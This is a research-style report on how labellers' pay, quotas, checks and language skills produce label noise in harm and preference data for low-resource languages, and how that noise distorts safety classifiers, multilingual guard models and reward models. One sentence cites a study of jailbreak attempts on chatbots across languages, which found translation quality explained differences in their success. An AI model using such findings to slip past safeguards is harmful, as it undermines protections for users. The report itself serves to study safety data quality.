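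These accounts do not include error rates. A time limit probably matters little for a plain insult, which a fluent reader recognises at once, but much more for an unfamiliar word that the rater would need to ask someone about. An expert also told GIZ that moderators could not skip any item in their queue. A rater who doesn't understand a post then has to guess, and the label doesn't show that it was a guess.

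The threat of losing work adds to the pressure. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), former moderators in Nairobi described being "on the bench", waiting without pay for the vendor to call them back, in one case for months at a time. According to The Decoder, a vendor could dismiss a whole team for missing its quota during a trial phase. A group penalty also gives raters a reason to share answers instead of labelling independently.

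Many of these workers have little money to fall back on. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyan data labellers often earn a few dollars a day. In a part of the article republished by Black Agenda Report, Michael Geoffrey Asia, a former labeller at Sama, says he earned about $240 a month there. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), Joan Kinyua of Kenya's Data Labelers Association describes sitting at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task would arrive, while still having to meet targets.

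### Matching a checker who misreads the post

Suppose a rater thinks a post is harmful with probability 0.7. The checker does not know the dialect, and the rater expects the checker to mark the post safe with probability 0.8. In the table, both estimates are assumed to be accurate.

| Label the rater writes | Chance of matching the checker | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20% | 70% |
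| Safe | 80% | 30% |

A rater paid for matching the checker will write "safe". Over 100 such posts, this raises expected matches from 20 to 80 and lowers expected correct labels from 70 to 30. The client sees only the rise in matches, which looks like an improvement.

Conscience or professional pride can lead a rater to label honestly even when a dishonest label would earn more money. Let *b* be the bonus for a match and *v* the value the rater places on being right. Writing "harmful" is worth 0.7*v* + 0.2*b*, and writing "safe" is worth 0.3*v* + 0.8*b*. The honest label, "harmful", is worth more to the rater only if *v* is more than 1.5 times *b*.

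Checking fewer posts weakens the temptation, because the rater risks the bonus less often. If the checker sees one post in 20, *v* has to exceed only 7.5% of *b*. But rare checks also do little to discourage skimming unless each failure is expensive. With the deduction from the earlier example, worth 100 posts' pay, the rater will again label this post honestly only if they value a correct label at more than 7.5 posts' pay. So a penalty large enough to stop skimming also gives a knowledgeable rater a strong reason to copy the checker's mistakes.

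The Nairobi vendors, where Kenyan analysts checked Kenyan moderators' decisions on Tanzanian posts, had the conditions for this problem. A former moderator called Vivian (a pseudonym) told AlgorithmWatch that even minor "disagreements with automated quality assessments" could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. She did not describe changing labels to avoid such disagreements.

Another moderator in the same article, Aman, comes from Ethiopia's Tigray region and had to judge posts about the war there. Aman said that the system flagged very ambiguous content, which affected reviewers' scores and bonuses. News reports and hate speech can be hard to tell apart in a war, and a rater from the region may be well placed to distinguish them. If a scoring system treats every post as equally difficult, that rater gets no credit for taking on the hard ones.

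When raters are scored on gold items, which have preset answers, they don't need to guess what a particular checker thinks. But if the person who wrote the answer didn't know the dialect, raters have the same incentive to guess what that person thought.

### A model of the company and the rater

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies principal-agent theory, an economic theory about paying for work that the employer cannot fully observe. In the paper, the principal (the employer) is an AI company, and the agent (the worker) is a rater who compares pairs of chatbot answers.

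The company first announces how it will pay. The rater then chooses η, the share of pairs to judge carefully, and answers the rest by flipping a coin. The company cannot see η. It can only ask a checker to judge *n* of the same pairs and count the matches. The chance of a match is:

(1 + *c*η) / 2

Here *c* is the average of 4(*p* − ½)(*pₑ* − ½) over all pairs, where *p* is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer and *pₑ* is the chance that the checker does. If both would always choose the same answer, *c* is 1, and the match rate rises from 50% for a rater who flips coins to 100% for one who is always careful. If every pair is a close call, with *p* and *pₑ* both 60%, *c* is only 0.04. A rater who is always careful then matches the checker on 52% of pairs, and about 2,500 checks are needed before the two-point difference from coin-flipping is twice its standard error.

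On three of four real preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked pairs to judge a rater's care with reasonable confidence. They point out that a rater may label about 1,000 pairs a week, so a company that could afford this much checking could have its experts do the labelling.

The rater's benefit is *G*(*w*) − *E*(η), where *w* is pay, η is effort, *G* is the value of the pay to the rater, and *E* is the burden of the effort. *G* rises more slowly as pay increases, which makes the rater averse to risk. The company's benefit is μ(η) − *w*, the value of careful labels minus pay. The company chooses the payment rule that maximizes its benefit, knowing that the rater will choose the η that maximizes their own and will refuse the job if it is worse than not working.

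If the company could see η, it would simply pay for the level it wanted. With checks alone, part of the rater's pay depends on luck, and the company has to compensate a risk-averse rater for that. Liu and colleagues prove how fast the resulting loss shrinks as checks increase:

- With a single bonus for reaching a set number of matches, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*In* log *n*).
- With pay that rises with every match, it shrinks in proportion to 1/(*In*), and no other kind of contract has a faster rate.

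*I* measures how much each check reveals about η and equals *c*²/(1 − *c*²η²) at the level of care the company would ideally choose. When there are already many checks, quadrupling their number cuts the loss to a quarter under the second contract, but only to a little under half under the first. When *c* is small, halving it means the company needs about four times as many checks for the same result. These are mathematical results, illustrated with preference data and assumed costs of effort. The researchers did not pay raters under different contracts.

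The model also helps separate the level of pay from its structure. A higher flat wage makes the rater more willing to take the job but gives no reason to be more careful, because the pay is the same either way. In practice, a higher wage might still encourage care, since people have more reason to keep a well-paid job, but the model does not include dismissal.

### What goes wrong when the company cannot read the language

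The contracts work only if *c* is positive, meaning that the checker and a careful rater usually favor the same label. A company that cannot read the language cannot easily tell whether they do. If a careful rater would label a dialect post harmful with probability 0.7 and the checker would do so with probability 0.2, *c* is 4 × 0.2 × (−0.3), or −0.24. The careful rater then matches the checker 38% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin matches it 50% of the time, so a bonus for matches pays more for guessing than for careful work.

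An average can hide a negative *c* on some posts. If *c* is −0.24 on the 30% of posts written in the unfamiliar dialect and 0.6 on the rest, the average is about 0.35 and the scheme seems to work. But a rater who recognises the dialect can write whatever the checker expects on those posts and be careful only with the others. Liu and colleagues rule out this behaviour by assuming that η is the same for every item and that a careful rater always reports an honest preference.

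The model also assumes that raters differ only in how careful they are. A Kenyan rater who studies a Tanzanian post for five minutes and still misunderstands it counts as fully careful, and a bonus won't teach them the words they don't know. A careless rater can also label every post "safe" instead of guessing at random, and when harmful posts are rare, those labels will match a good checker's nearly every time.

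The model also omits the vendor. If the client pays the vendor for high agreement, and the vendor employs both the rater and the checker, the checker may gain from approving doubtful labels. The match rate would then reflect their shared interest as well as the rater's work.

Liu and colleagues propose a repeat test, in which the same rater labels some items twice, so the company doesn't need a second person who reads the language. The chance that the rater gives the same answer both times is ½ + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ reflects how often careful people change their minds. Each repeat check reveals more than an expert check whenever 1 − δ is greater than *c*, as it often will be for close calls. But the test would not catch a rater who always writes "safe", remembers the earlier answer or consistently misreads *shoga*.

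### The 2022 crowdsourcing experiment

In *Beyond Counting Datasets*, Yu, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of screening raters for language skills. They posted product reviews on Mechanical Turk in six languages and asked workers how positive or negative each one was, using the reviewers' own star ratings as the right answers. In four of the languages, they posted the same task again for workers who held the site's basic language qualification. All workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier tasks.

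| Language | Labels collected without the qualification | Labels collected with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 200 | – | 77% | – |
| Spanish | 200 | 140 | 51.5% | 95% |
| German | 200 | 40 | 48.5% | 95% |
| French | 200 | 60 | 57% | 100% |
| Chinese | 200 | 30 | 53.5% | 80% |
| Japanese | 200 | – | 65.5% | – |

Accuracy here is the share of reviews correctly labeled as positive or negative, so guessing would score 50%. The instructions told people to do the task only if they had native proficiency, but the open groups in Spanish and German did no better than guessing. If careful Spanish raters are right 95% of the time and everyone else guesses, the Spanish group's 51.5% accuracy implies that only about 3% of its labels came from careful raters.

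Poor language skills are only part of the explanation. The open English group reached just 77% on a task that should be trivial for a native speaker, so some workers were probably careless regardless of language. Requiring a high approval rate did not screen them out. It may favor people who have learned to get past checks, though the study did not examine this.

Workers also had to translate an English sentence, which showed who was using software. Yu and colleagues forbade online translators and chose a sentence that many of those tools got wrong. They report that 33% of workers without the qualification pasted in machine translations, compared with 7% of those with it. The 7% figure is based on very few people, since at ten reviews per assignment, the 270 labels from qualified workers represent about 27 assignments, two of which contained a pasted translation.

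Screening slowed data collection. The open tasks filled within seven hours, while the restricted ones expired after four days with 30 to 140 of the 200 labels. The qualification also cost an extra dollar per assignment. As an alternative, the researchers had a native speaker mark the translations and kept only submissions whose translations were accepted and not produced by software. This raised accuracy from 63.5% to 81%.

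The experiment changed who was allowed to do the work but not the pay, time limits or penalties, so it can't show whether better incentives would have made the original workers more careful. It also used reviews, which are easier to judge than coded insults.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Once chatbots became widely available, workers could paste in chatbot text as they had pasted translations. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers to write free text, and 44 said they had seen answers written by a language model. This is not an estimate of how many workers do it. These researchers' most common clue was a writing style typical of AI, and only five of them used detection software. A harm label such as "safe" has no writing style, so it gives no such clue about whether a person or a model chose it.

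A chatbot's suggestions can affect raters' labels even when raters do not copy them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave some of its 410 annotators suggestions from a language model during subjective tasks. These annotators worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When language models were tested against these labels, their F1 scores rose by as much as 0.56 in some categories. A client that tests its classifier on such labels could therefore overestimate how well it works. Because the study supplied the suggestions, it does not show how often raters secretly seek such help.

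*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) describes a way to look for labels copied from a chatbot when nobody knows the right answers. The method measures how much one rater's labels help predict another's once a chatbot's labels are known. Copied labels should add almost nothing. The tests included toxicity data, and the researchers chose the five models they used to generate labels because other common models refused to answer questions about toxicity. The method is weaker with a small team because raters who share a misreading would look like independent human judges, since their labels also help predict one another's.

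Even a valid language test qualifies only an account, so the person who passed it may not be the one doing the work. GIZ cites a case from earlier research in which a worker who kept losing access to a platform continued working through relatives' accounts. Such workarounds are understandable when a platform can close an account without explanation.

### How far the evidence reaches low-resource languages

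Much of the testimony comes from Kenya, but it rarely mentions the language of the texts. Asia's work at Sama included describing videos and drawing boxes around faces. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on 113 interviews in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, is about working conditions. These sources document quotas and lost income among people in countries where low-resource languages are spoken, but they do not measure how those pressures affected labels in Swahili or any other language.

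The measured effects on accuracy and machine translation come from high-resource languages, and Liu and colleagues used mostly English preference datasets for their calculations. Even for English, the claim that raters write what they expect a checker to write is inferred from theory.

A scarcity of qualified speakers could make these effects stronger or weaker. Yu and colleagues counted 93,056 active workers on Prolific whose first language was English and 89 whose first language was Swahili. A vendor with few qualified speakers would find it hard to replace one, so a threat of dismissal would be less convincing. But an officer of the Data Labelers Association told Computer Weekly, in *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, that employers have little reason to pay more because so many people want data work. Both can be true if a vendor treats all Swahili speakers as interchangeable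 and doesn't notice when it loses its only rater from Tanzania.

Qualified checkers are scarce too, so when a checker disagrees with a rater, the checker is more likely to be wrong than in English. In 2022, Mechanical Turk offered its language qualification only for Spanish, German, French, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A client who wanted a similar test for Hausa would have had to find a Hausa speaker to write and mark it.

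## How label noise affects safety classifiers

A classifier learns to predict the label that a rater would assign. If raters miss harmful posts more often than they wrongly flag harmless ones, or the reverse, the classifier learns the same bias, however large its training set is.

### What a classifier learns from one-sided errors

Take a group of posts that look alike to the classifier, and let p be the share that careful, competent judges would call harmful. Suppose raters miss a share a of harmful posts and wrongly flag a share b of safe ones. A harmful label then comes either from a harmful post that the rater caught or from a safe post that the rater wrongly flagged. The share of the group with a harmful label is:

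q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

The classifier sees only labels, so it learns q instead of p.

Suppose raters label 10,000 posts, of which 5% are harmful. They miss 30% of the harmful posts (a = 0.30) and wrongly flag 3% of the safe ones (b = 0.03).

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Safe posts | 285 | 9,215 | 9,500 |
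| Total | 635 | 9,365 | 10,000 |

Only 4.35% of the labels are wrong, but 45% of the harmful labels are on safe posts.

Suppose a classifier learns exactly q, the probability that raters label a post harmful, and flags posts when q is above 0.5. It will flag only posts whose probability of being harmful, p, is above (0.5 − 0.03) / 0.67, or about 0.70. It leaves posts with p = 0.6 online, although they are more often harmful than not. If the raters' false positive and false negative rates were swapped, the cut-off would fall to about 0.30, and the classifier would remove many posts that are probably safe.

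A multilingual classifier can have a different effective cut-off in each language, even when the developer sets the same threshold for all of them. If raters miss 5% of harmful English posts and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones, the English cut-off is 0.51. If raters miss 30% of harmful Swahili posts, a Swahili post must be much more clearly harmful before the classifier flags it.

Noisy labels also distort test results. A perfect classifier would flag all 500 harmful posts, but only 350 of them are labelled harmful. Its measured precision (the share of flagged posts that are labelled harmful) would be 70%, and its measured recall (the share of posts labelled harmful that it flags) would be 350 out of 635, or 55%. A classifier that reproduced all the raters' mistakes would score 100% on both, so a developer who relied on this test would choose it over the perfect classifier.

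However, as long as a + b is less than 1, q still rises whenever p rises, so the most harmful posts still get the highest scores. A developer who knew a and b could restore the intended cut-off by flagging posts with a q of 0.365 or higher. But measuring a requires harmful posts with trustworthy labels, and a random check of 500 posts would find only about 25 harmful posts. If raters had missed 30% of them, the 95% confidence interval for a would run from roughly 12% to 48%.

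### Why more data cures only some errors

If raters make random mistakes at the same rate e on harmful and safe posts, the formula becomes q = (1 − 2e)p + e. Here q equals 0.5 exactly when p does, so the noise doesn't move the cut-off. It only brings the values of q closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart, and enough extra data makes up for this. With e = 0.2, each value's distance from 0.5 shrinks to 60% of what it was, so the classifier needs roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels to measure it equally well.

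Extra data does not correct one-sided errors. A million more labels with the same a and b would let the classifier estimate q more precisely, but the cut-off would stay at 0.70.

Errors that a whole team shares on particular posts are harder still to correct. Suppose every Kenyan rater reads the Tanzanian *shoga* ("friend") as a slur. Then 200 posts using the word in its Tanzanian sense would give the classifier 200 examples of the same wrong label, and 2,000 would only make it more confident in that label. Knowing the average a and b would not help, because b is 1 for these posts. If the same team labelled the test set, the classifier's mistake would count as a correct prediction.

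### Early experiments on Hausa and Yoruba

The best-known experiments on natural noise in African languages used news-topic labels instead of harm labels. The Hausa and Yoruba datasets, published in 2020, have two labels per training text, one from a person and one from automatic rules. Comparing the two labels gives the actual error rate, which is usually unknown.

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) used these datasets to test BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The labelling errors were far from random. In Hausa, the rules often labelled politics as "Nigeria" and assigned many other topics to "world". For the topic "Nigeria", wrong labels outnumbered right ones. A classifier can tolerate a lot of noise if the right label is still the most common one for each topic, as it was in Yoruba. If it is not, as in Hausa, a classifier trained on more data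 of the same kind will learn the wrong label.

*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) reports label error rates of 33% in Yoruba and 50% in Hausa. A method for removing suspect labels lowered these rates only to 31% and 47%, because it discarded correct labels along with wrong ones. Neither this method nor a second one consistently outperformed ordinary BERT.

The same work also added artificial errors to other data. When the noise rate rose from 10% to 30%, BERT's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 73.0% in one series of tests, but only from 84.8% to 82.0% in another. The noise rate alone therefore does not predict how much accuracy will fall.

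*Natural language processing for African languages* notes that adding noisily labelled data can make a classifier worse than training on a small clean set alone. Some of the methods it tests use a small clean set to estimate how often each true label is recorded as each possible label, then adjust the training for these rates. Estimating these rates is the many-label version of estimating a and b.

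### Artificial noise is easier than real noise

Later work has compared different kinds of noise more systematically. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), which proposes a method for detecting wrong labels, corrupted 20% or 40% of the labels in five text datasets by swapping them at random, moving them to the next category on the list, or making errors depend on the features of the text. It then used three datasets with natural noise, including the Hausa and Yoruba topic datasets from 2020.

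*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared artificial label noise with two natural kinds on SemEval, a text-classification task. The natural noise came from a language model's labels and from a majority vote of 164 automatic labelling rules. The language model's labels were wrong about half the time, so the researchers set the artificial noise to 50%. DyGen, an existing correction method, did better on the artificial noise, which the researchers attribute to its simpler patterns. They concluded that a language model's errors resemble real-world noise more than artificial noise.

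Tests with random errors therefore probably understate the damage from noisy labels. The 50% rate does not apply to harm labels. When there are many categories, the right label can still be the most common one even if half the labels are wrong, but when there are only two, labels that are wrong at random half the time contain no information.

The closest evidence on abusive comments comes from Indian languages. *Multi-Stage Training for Abusive Comment Detection in Indic Languages* (2026) estimates that 9–10% of its training labels are wrong. The researchers examined the comments that one of their models had misclassified, about 12% of the training data. After they flipped labels in the training data, the F1 score reached 97%, up from about 89% for that model. They took this as confirmation that the training labels were noisy and concluded that the test set was noisy too.

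The rise in F1 is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may be right. If someone changes the 12% of labels that a model disagrees with to match the model, agreement will rise even if the original labels were correct. A native speaker would have to read the comments to find out whether the model or the labels were wrong. This method also misses errors that the model has learned from the labels. For example, a model that has learned the team's misreading of *shoga* will agree with the team's labels on those posts.

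### Hate-speech detectors in eight languages

Public hate-speech detectors perform very differently across languages, but the differences do not correspond to how well raters agree in each language. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022 and had native speakers label 540,000 of them. Three people labelled each of these as hate, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy. The study covers eight languages, none of them low-resource, and, separately, four countries where English was the main language on Twitter.

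The researchers tested existing detectors against these labels and did not train any on them. Among the models that give every tweet a score, the best in every language was Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. The table shows its average precision, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of hateful tweets.

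| Language | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Hateful tweets | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.51 | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.11% | 0.21 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.50% | 0.02 |

Noisy test labels do not seem to explain the low scores, because precision is not lower in the languages with less agreement. Turkish has the highest agreement and by far the lowest precision, while Spanish has the lowest agreement and the second-highest precision. Across the eight languages, the correlation between agreement and precision is about −0.4. The rarity of hate does not explain the Turkish result either, since hateful tweets are almost as common in Turkish as in French. The detector seems to be much worse at Turkish.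 These scores are imprecise, however, because the random samples contained few hateful tweets (only 32 in Portuguese).

The detectors also performed poorly on English from every country except India. Average precision was 0.28 for India, 0.10 for Kenya, 0.07 for the United States and 0.05 for Nigeria. The Kenyan score was higher than the American one, although the researchers found no detector built for Kenya.

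Even trained native speakers missed many hateful tweets in a study by Tonneau and colleagues. The lead author reviewed every tweet that at least one of the three raters had called hate. Of the 423 hateful tweets in the study's breakdown, 169 were flagged by one rater, 151 by two and 103 by all three. If the final labels are right, the average rater missed 39% of these tweets, more than the 30% in the worked example. A plain majority vote would have missed the 169 tweets that only one rater flagged.

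The review also mattered for false alarms. In a sample of 30,000 tweets with 75 hateful ones, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others would add about 30 false hate labels. But the review could not recover a hateful tweet that all three raters had missed, and it depended on one person's judgement in eight languages.

The detectors were much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them. No cut-off gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1, which Tonneau and colleagues also tested, caught most hateful tweets but wrongly flagged a great many others. About half of the hateful tweets were among the highest-scoring 3.2%. Many false alarms were offensive tweets, which insulted someone without attacking a protected group. On average, these made up 38% of the top 0.5%. A detector would make this mistake if its training labels mixed insults with hate, but also if it relied mainly on swear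 words.

Human reviewers could work through such a ranking from the top. In a simulation using the platform's reported number of moderators, this prevented an average of only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Reaching a high level of prevention took about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. Arabic had about nine times as many tweets, which may account for most of that difference.

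### Removal decisions as training labels

The study also shows how a developer could mislabel tweets by reusing moderation outcomes as hate labels. Five months after posting, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, so labels based on removal would miss about 80% of hate. Many harmless tweets had also disappeared, because users had deleted them or Twitter had suspended the accounts. After adjusting for other features of the tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6).

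In the formula for noisy labels, that difference is 1 − a − b. If it is 0.026, a certainly hateful post would be barely more likely to carry a "removed" label than a certainly harmless one, and a classifier could learn almost nothing about hate from such labels. A platform's own records would be more useful because they include the reason for each removal, but they would still omit the hateful posts that nobody acted on.

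### Guard models with translated and machine-made labels

Many recent multilingual guard models learn from few or no human labels in the languages they cover. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced guard models trained on 1.91 million user-chatbot exchanges in 17 languages. According to *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on chatbot safety in Polish, this training data relies heavily on machine translation, mostly of the existing WildGuardMix dataset, and software converted the old harm categories into new ones.

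When a labelled dataset is translated, a wrong label in the original can recur in every language. The classifier is then trained on the 17 copies as if they were separate judgements, although they all rest on one. Translation also adds errors when it makes an insult milder or harsher but leaves the label unchanged.

Alibaba combined translated labels with machine-made ones for its guard models (*YuFeng-XGuard*, 2026). A language model translated BeaverTails, an existing safety dataset, into 25 languages, including Swahili. A second model checked whether each label still fitted, and the developers removed cases where it did not. For the wider training set, one model wrote labels and explanations and a stronger one checked them. The developers discarded some examples whose new label contradicted the original, about 10% of the data. This figure does not measure the error rate, because the source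 datasets had different safety standards. The checks could also remove correct labels when the checking model misinterprets an example, which may happen most often in the languages where it performs worst.

*YuFeng-XGuard* compares several guard models on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic text. The table shows F1 scores for user prompts. WildGuard is an older guard model trained in English on WildGuardMix.

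| Guard model | English | French | Arabic | Indonesian | Other languages, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 88.8 | 78.9 | 20.5 | 42.1 | 43.3 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 87.5 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 80.2 | 76.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 87.7 | 91.3 | 84.1 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

WildGuard and PolyGuard were trained on largely the same labels, but PolyGuard's training text was translated into more languages. The gap between English and Arabic is 68 points for WildGuard and only 5 for PolyGuard, so WildGuard's main problem in Arabic was probably a lack of Arabic training text, not wrong labels. The two also have different base models (the general language models that developers turn into guard models), so translation may not explain the whole difference.

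The table gives no separate result for Swahili. Onuoha and colleagues list Swahili among the languages in RTP-LX, but *YuFeng-XGuard* averages its result with those of other languages, which could hide a serious weakness in Swahili.

### SEA-Guard and its Burmese labels

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write new examples about life in Southeast Asia instead of translating an English dataset. The finished dataset has about 870,000 examples per language. A model judged each example ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the researchers averaged the scores to determine the label. For example, six judgements of "harmful" and four of "sensitive" (0.5) gave an average of 0.8, and the example was labelled "harmful" because its average was above 0.66.

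Ten judgements by one model are less independent than judgements by ten separate raters. A model that has not learned that a phrase is insulting in Burmese will probably miss the insult all ten times.

Human reviewers found that many of the Burmese examples were poor. Thirty-two native speakers each reviewed 100 examples, and 8.24% of these had both poor writing and a wrong label. Tasawong and colleagues say that most of the flawed examples were in Burmese, where the text sometimes slipped into Thai or English. Since 8.24% of 3,200 reviews is about 264, at least 132 flawed examples were Burmese. Only four of the reviewers were Burmese speakers. If they reviewed 400 examples between them, about a third or more of the Burmese examples had both problems.

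This noise did little visible damage on one test. On prompts that native speakers had written in their own languages, the largest model, SEA-Guard-12B, had an AUPRC (a measure very similar to average precision) of 98.8 out of 100 for Myanmar and 99.2 on average. The result fits the theory if the Burmese errors were random, because a very large dataset can make up for random noise. But scores near 100 also suggest that the test was easy and might not reveal the damage.

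When the researchers varied the number of examples per language, performance did not rise consistently between 200,000 and 600,000 examples, but it improved substantially at one million. They suggest that diminishing returns and accumulating noise explain the uneven results.

### Same prompts in English and in local languages

A harder test in the same work separates the effect of language from that of content. Annotators translated culturally sensitive English prompts into local languages, so each model judged the same requests, with the same correct answers, in both versions. The table compares the AUPRC of SEA-Guard-12B and PolyGuard-Ministral 8B, a version of PolyGuard.

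| Country | PolyGuard, English | PolyGuard, local language | SEA-Guard, English | SEA-Guard, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 48.2 | 38.9 | 52.2 | 49.3 |
| Thailand | 64.2 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 79.6 |
| Philippines | 73.7 | 50.9 | 75.3 | 73.0 |
| Malaysia | 50.5 | 35.9 | 56.9 | 51.1 |
| Indonesia | 61.2 | 54.7 | 79.6 | 71.0 |
| Myanmar | 20.7 | 7.2 | 18.7 | 24.3 |
| Vietnam | 54.7 | 53.4 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
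| Average | 53.3 | 41.5 | 60.3 | 59.5 |

Changing the language lowered PolyGuard's score by 12 points on average and SEA-Guard's by less than one. Both models already scored poorly on the English versions, so the cultural content, rather than the language, causes much of the difficulty.

The low scores for Myanmar are weak evidence about Burmese. The published F1 scores and false-positive rates imply that the English Myanmar set has only about 8 harmful prompts and 207 others, whereas at least a third of the Thai prompts are harmful. A random ranking would therefore score about 4 for Myanmar and more than 30 for Thailand. With so few harmful prompts, re-ranking just one or two could also change the Myanmar score considerably.

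On this test, SEA-Guard-12B ranks prompts better than PolyGuard but wrongly flags 56% of the harmless English prompts and 49% of the translated ones. Good ranking with a cut-off that is too low could come from training labels that flagged too many safe examples, or from a deliberate choice to treat sensitive prompts as harmful. The published results do not show which of these caused it.

### How much of the gap comes from the labels

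AfriHate offers a useful comparison because some models had no training labels. Muhammad and colleagues tested SetFit, a method for training classifiers on very few examples, and reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. SetFit scored 44.4 in Swahili and 23.6 in Hausa without labelled examples, and 74.9 and 55.4 in the 20-example setting. The gap between the two languages was about 21 points in the first setting and 20 in the second.

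The initial gap may exist because the base model knows Swahili better or because the Swahili tweets are easier to classify. Noisy training labels could not have caused it. Noisy test labels are an unlikely cause, because agreement was lower in Swahili (0.55) than in Hausa (0.75), and less consistent test labels should have lowered the Swahili score.

Across all 15 languages, the correlation between agreement and the 20-example SetFit score is only 0.31. It rises to 0.65 without Swahili, which has fairly low agreement but the highest score. Label quality may therefore matter, but a correlation that depends so heavily on one language is weak evidence. AfriHate's method of selecting tweets also affected both agreement and task difficulty.

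A shortage of harmful examples can also look like label noise. A classifier trained on few hateful Yoruba posts will miss many new ones, even if every label is correct. Muhammad and colleagues suggest that for languages like Yoruba, with few hateful examples to train on, prompting a large language model may detect hate better than training a smaller classifier.

Translation quality is another possible cause. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski of attempts to make chatbots give harmful answers in different languages. The study found that translation quality was the main explanation for the remaining differences in success between languages. It tested chatbots, not classifiers, but a guard model trained or tested on translated prompts could have the same problem. The model might score poorly because the translation garbled the prompts, even though their labels were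 right for the original English.

A classifier's performance also depends on its base model when the labels stay the same. Tasawong and colleagues trained several other base models on 100,000 of their examples and found that only the ones they selected performed well.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of wrong harm labels in a low-resource language. The Hausa and Yoruba topic datasets come closest, because they have clean and noisy labels for the same texts. But automatic rules produced the errors in their noisy labels, whereas human annotators can make errors because they are tired, rushing to meet a quota or copying a checker's mistakes.

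## How label noise affects reward models

A reward model gives each chatbot answer a score, but raters usually record only which of two answers is better. Training therefore sets the gap between scores based on how often raters choose each kind of answer. Wrong labels change those frequencies, so they can distort the scores even when most labels still favor the better answer.

### From preferences to rewards

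Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers the first is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two responses have equal rewards, the probability p that a rater prefers the first is 50%. A gap of 1 in favor of the first raises p to 73%, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. The gap can also be calculated from the probability: r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

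Now suppose that each label has the same chance, e, of being the reverse of what a careful rater would have chosen. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse this kind of noise. The probability that the first answer wins a recorded comparison then follows the same formula as random errors in harm labels:

(1 − 2e)p + e

Under the contract model described earlier, a rater can label 40% of pairs at random. Half of those random labels are wrong, so the rater's flip rate is 20%. The table shows what a reward model learns from such labels.

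| True preference | True reward gap | Recorded preference | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

Flipped labels shrink the learned reward gap between two answers most when one is clearly better. If 20% of labels are flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of recorded comparisons, so the gap cannot exceed 1.39, however dangerous the worse answer is. The limit is 2.20 with 10% flipped and 0.85 with 30%. The better answer still gets the higher reward as long as the flip rate is below 50%, so a test that checks only the order of the two answers would not detect the smaller gap.

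A developer cannot tell from the labels alone how many of them are flips. A recorded preference of 74% could come from a true preference of 90% with 20% flips, or from a population in which 74% of people actually prefer that answer. Correcting for flips in the second case would overstate how many people prefer it.

### How many more labels a noisy language needs

As with harm labels, random flips increase the number of labels needed. When raters are almost evenly split, that number grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. A language with 10% flips then needs about 1.6 times as many labels as one with none, and a language with 30% flips needs 6.25 times as many.

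Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that gives the same ratio. The bound is proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters to learn, n is the number of comparisons, and e is the flip rate. For pairs with a true preference of 90%, a standard large-sample calculation gives a ratio of about six instead of four. All these figures assume that the developer knows the flip rate and corrects for it.

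Agreement figures for preference labels would help estimate flip rates if they existed for each language. On pairs with an obvious winner, two raters who each independently flip 10% of labels agree on 82% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.64. If each flips 30%, they agree on 58%, for a kappa of 0.16. On pairs where careful people disagree, however, a low kappa is weak evidence of a high flip rate.

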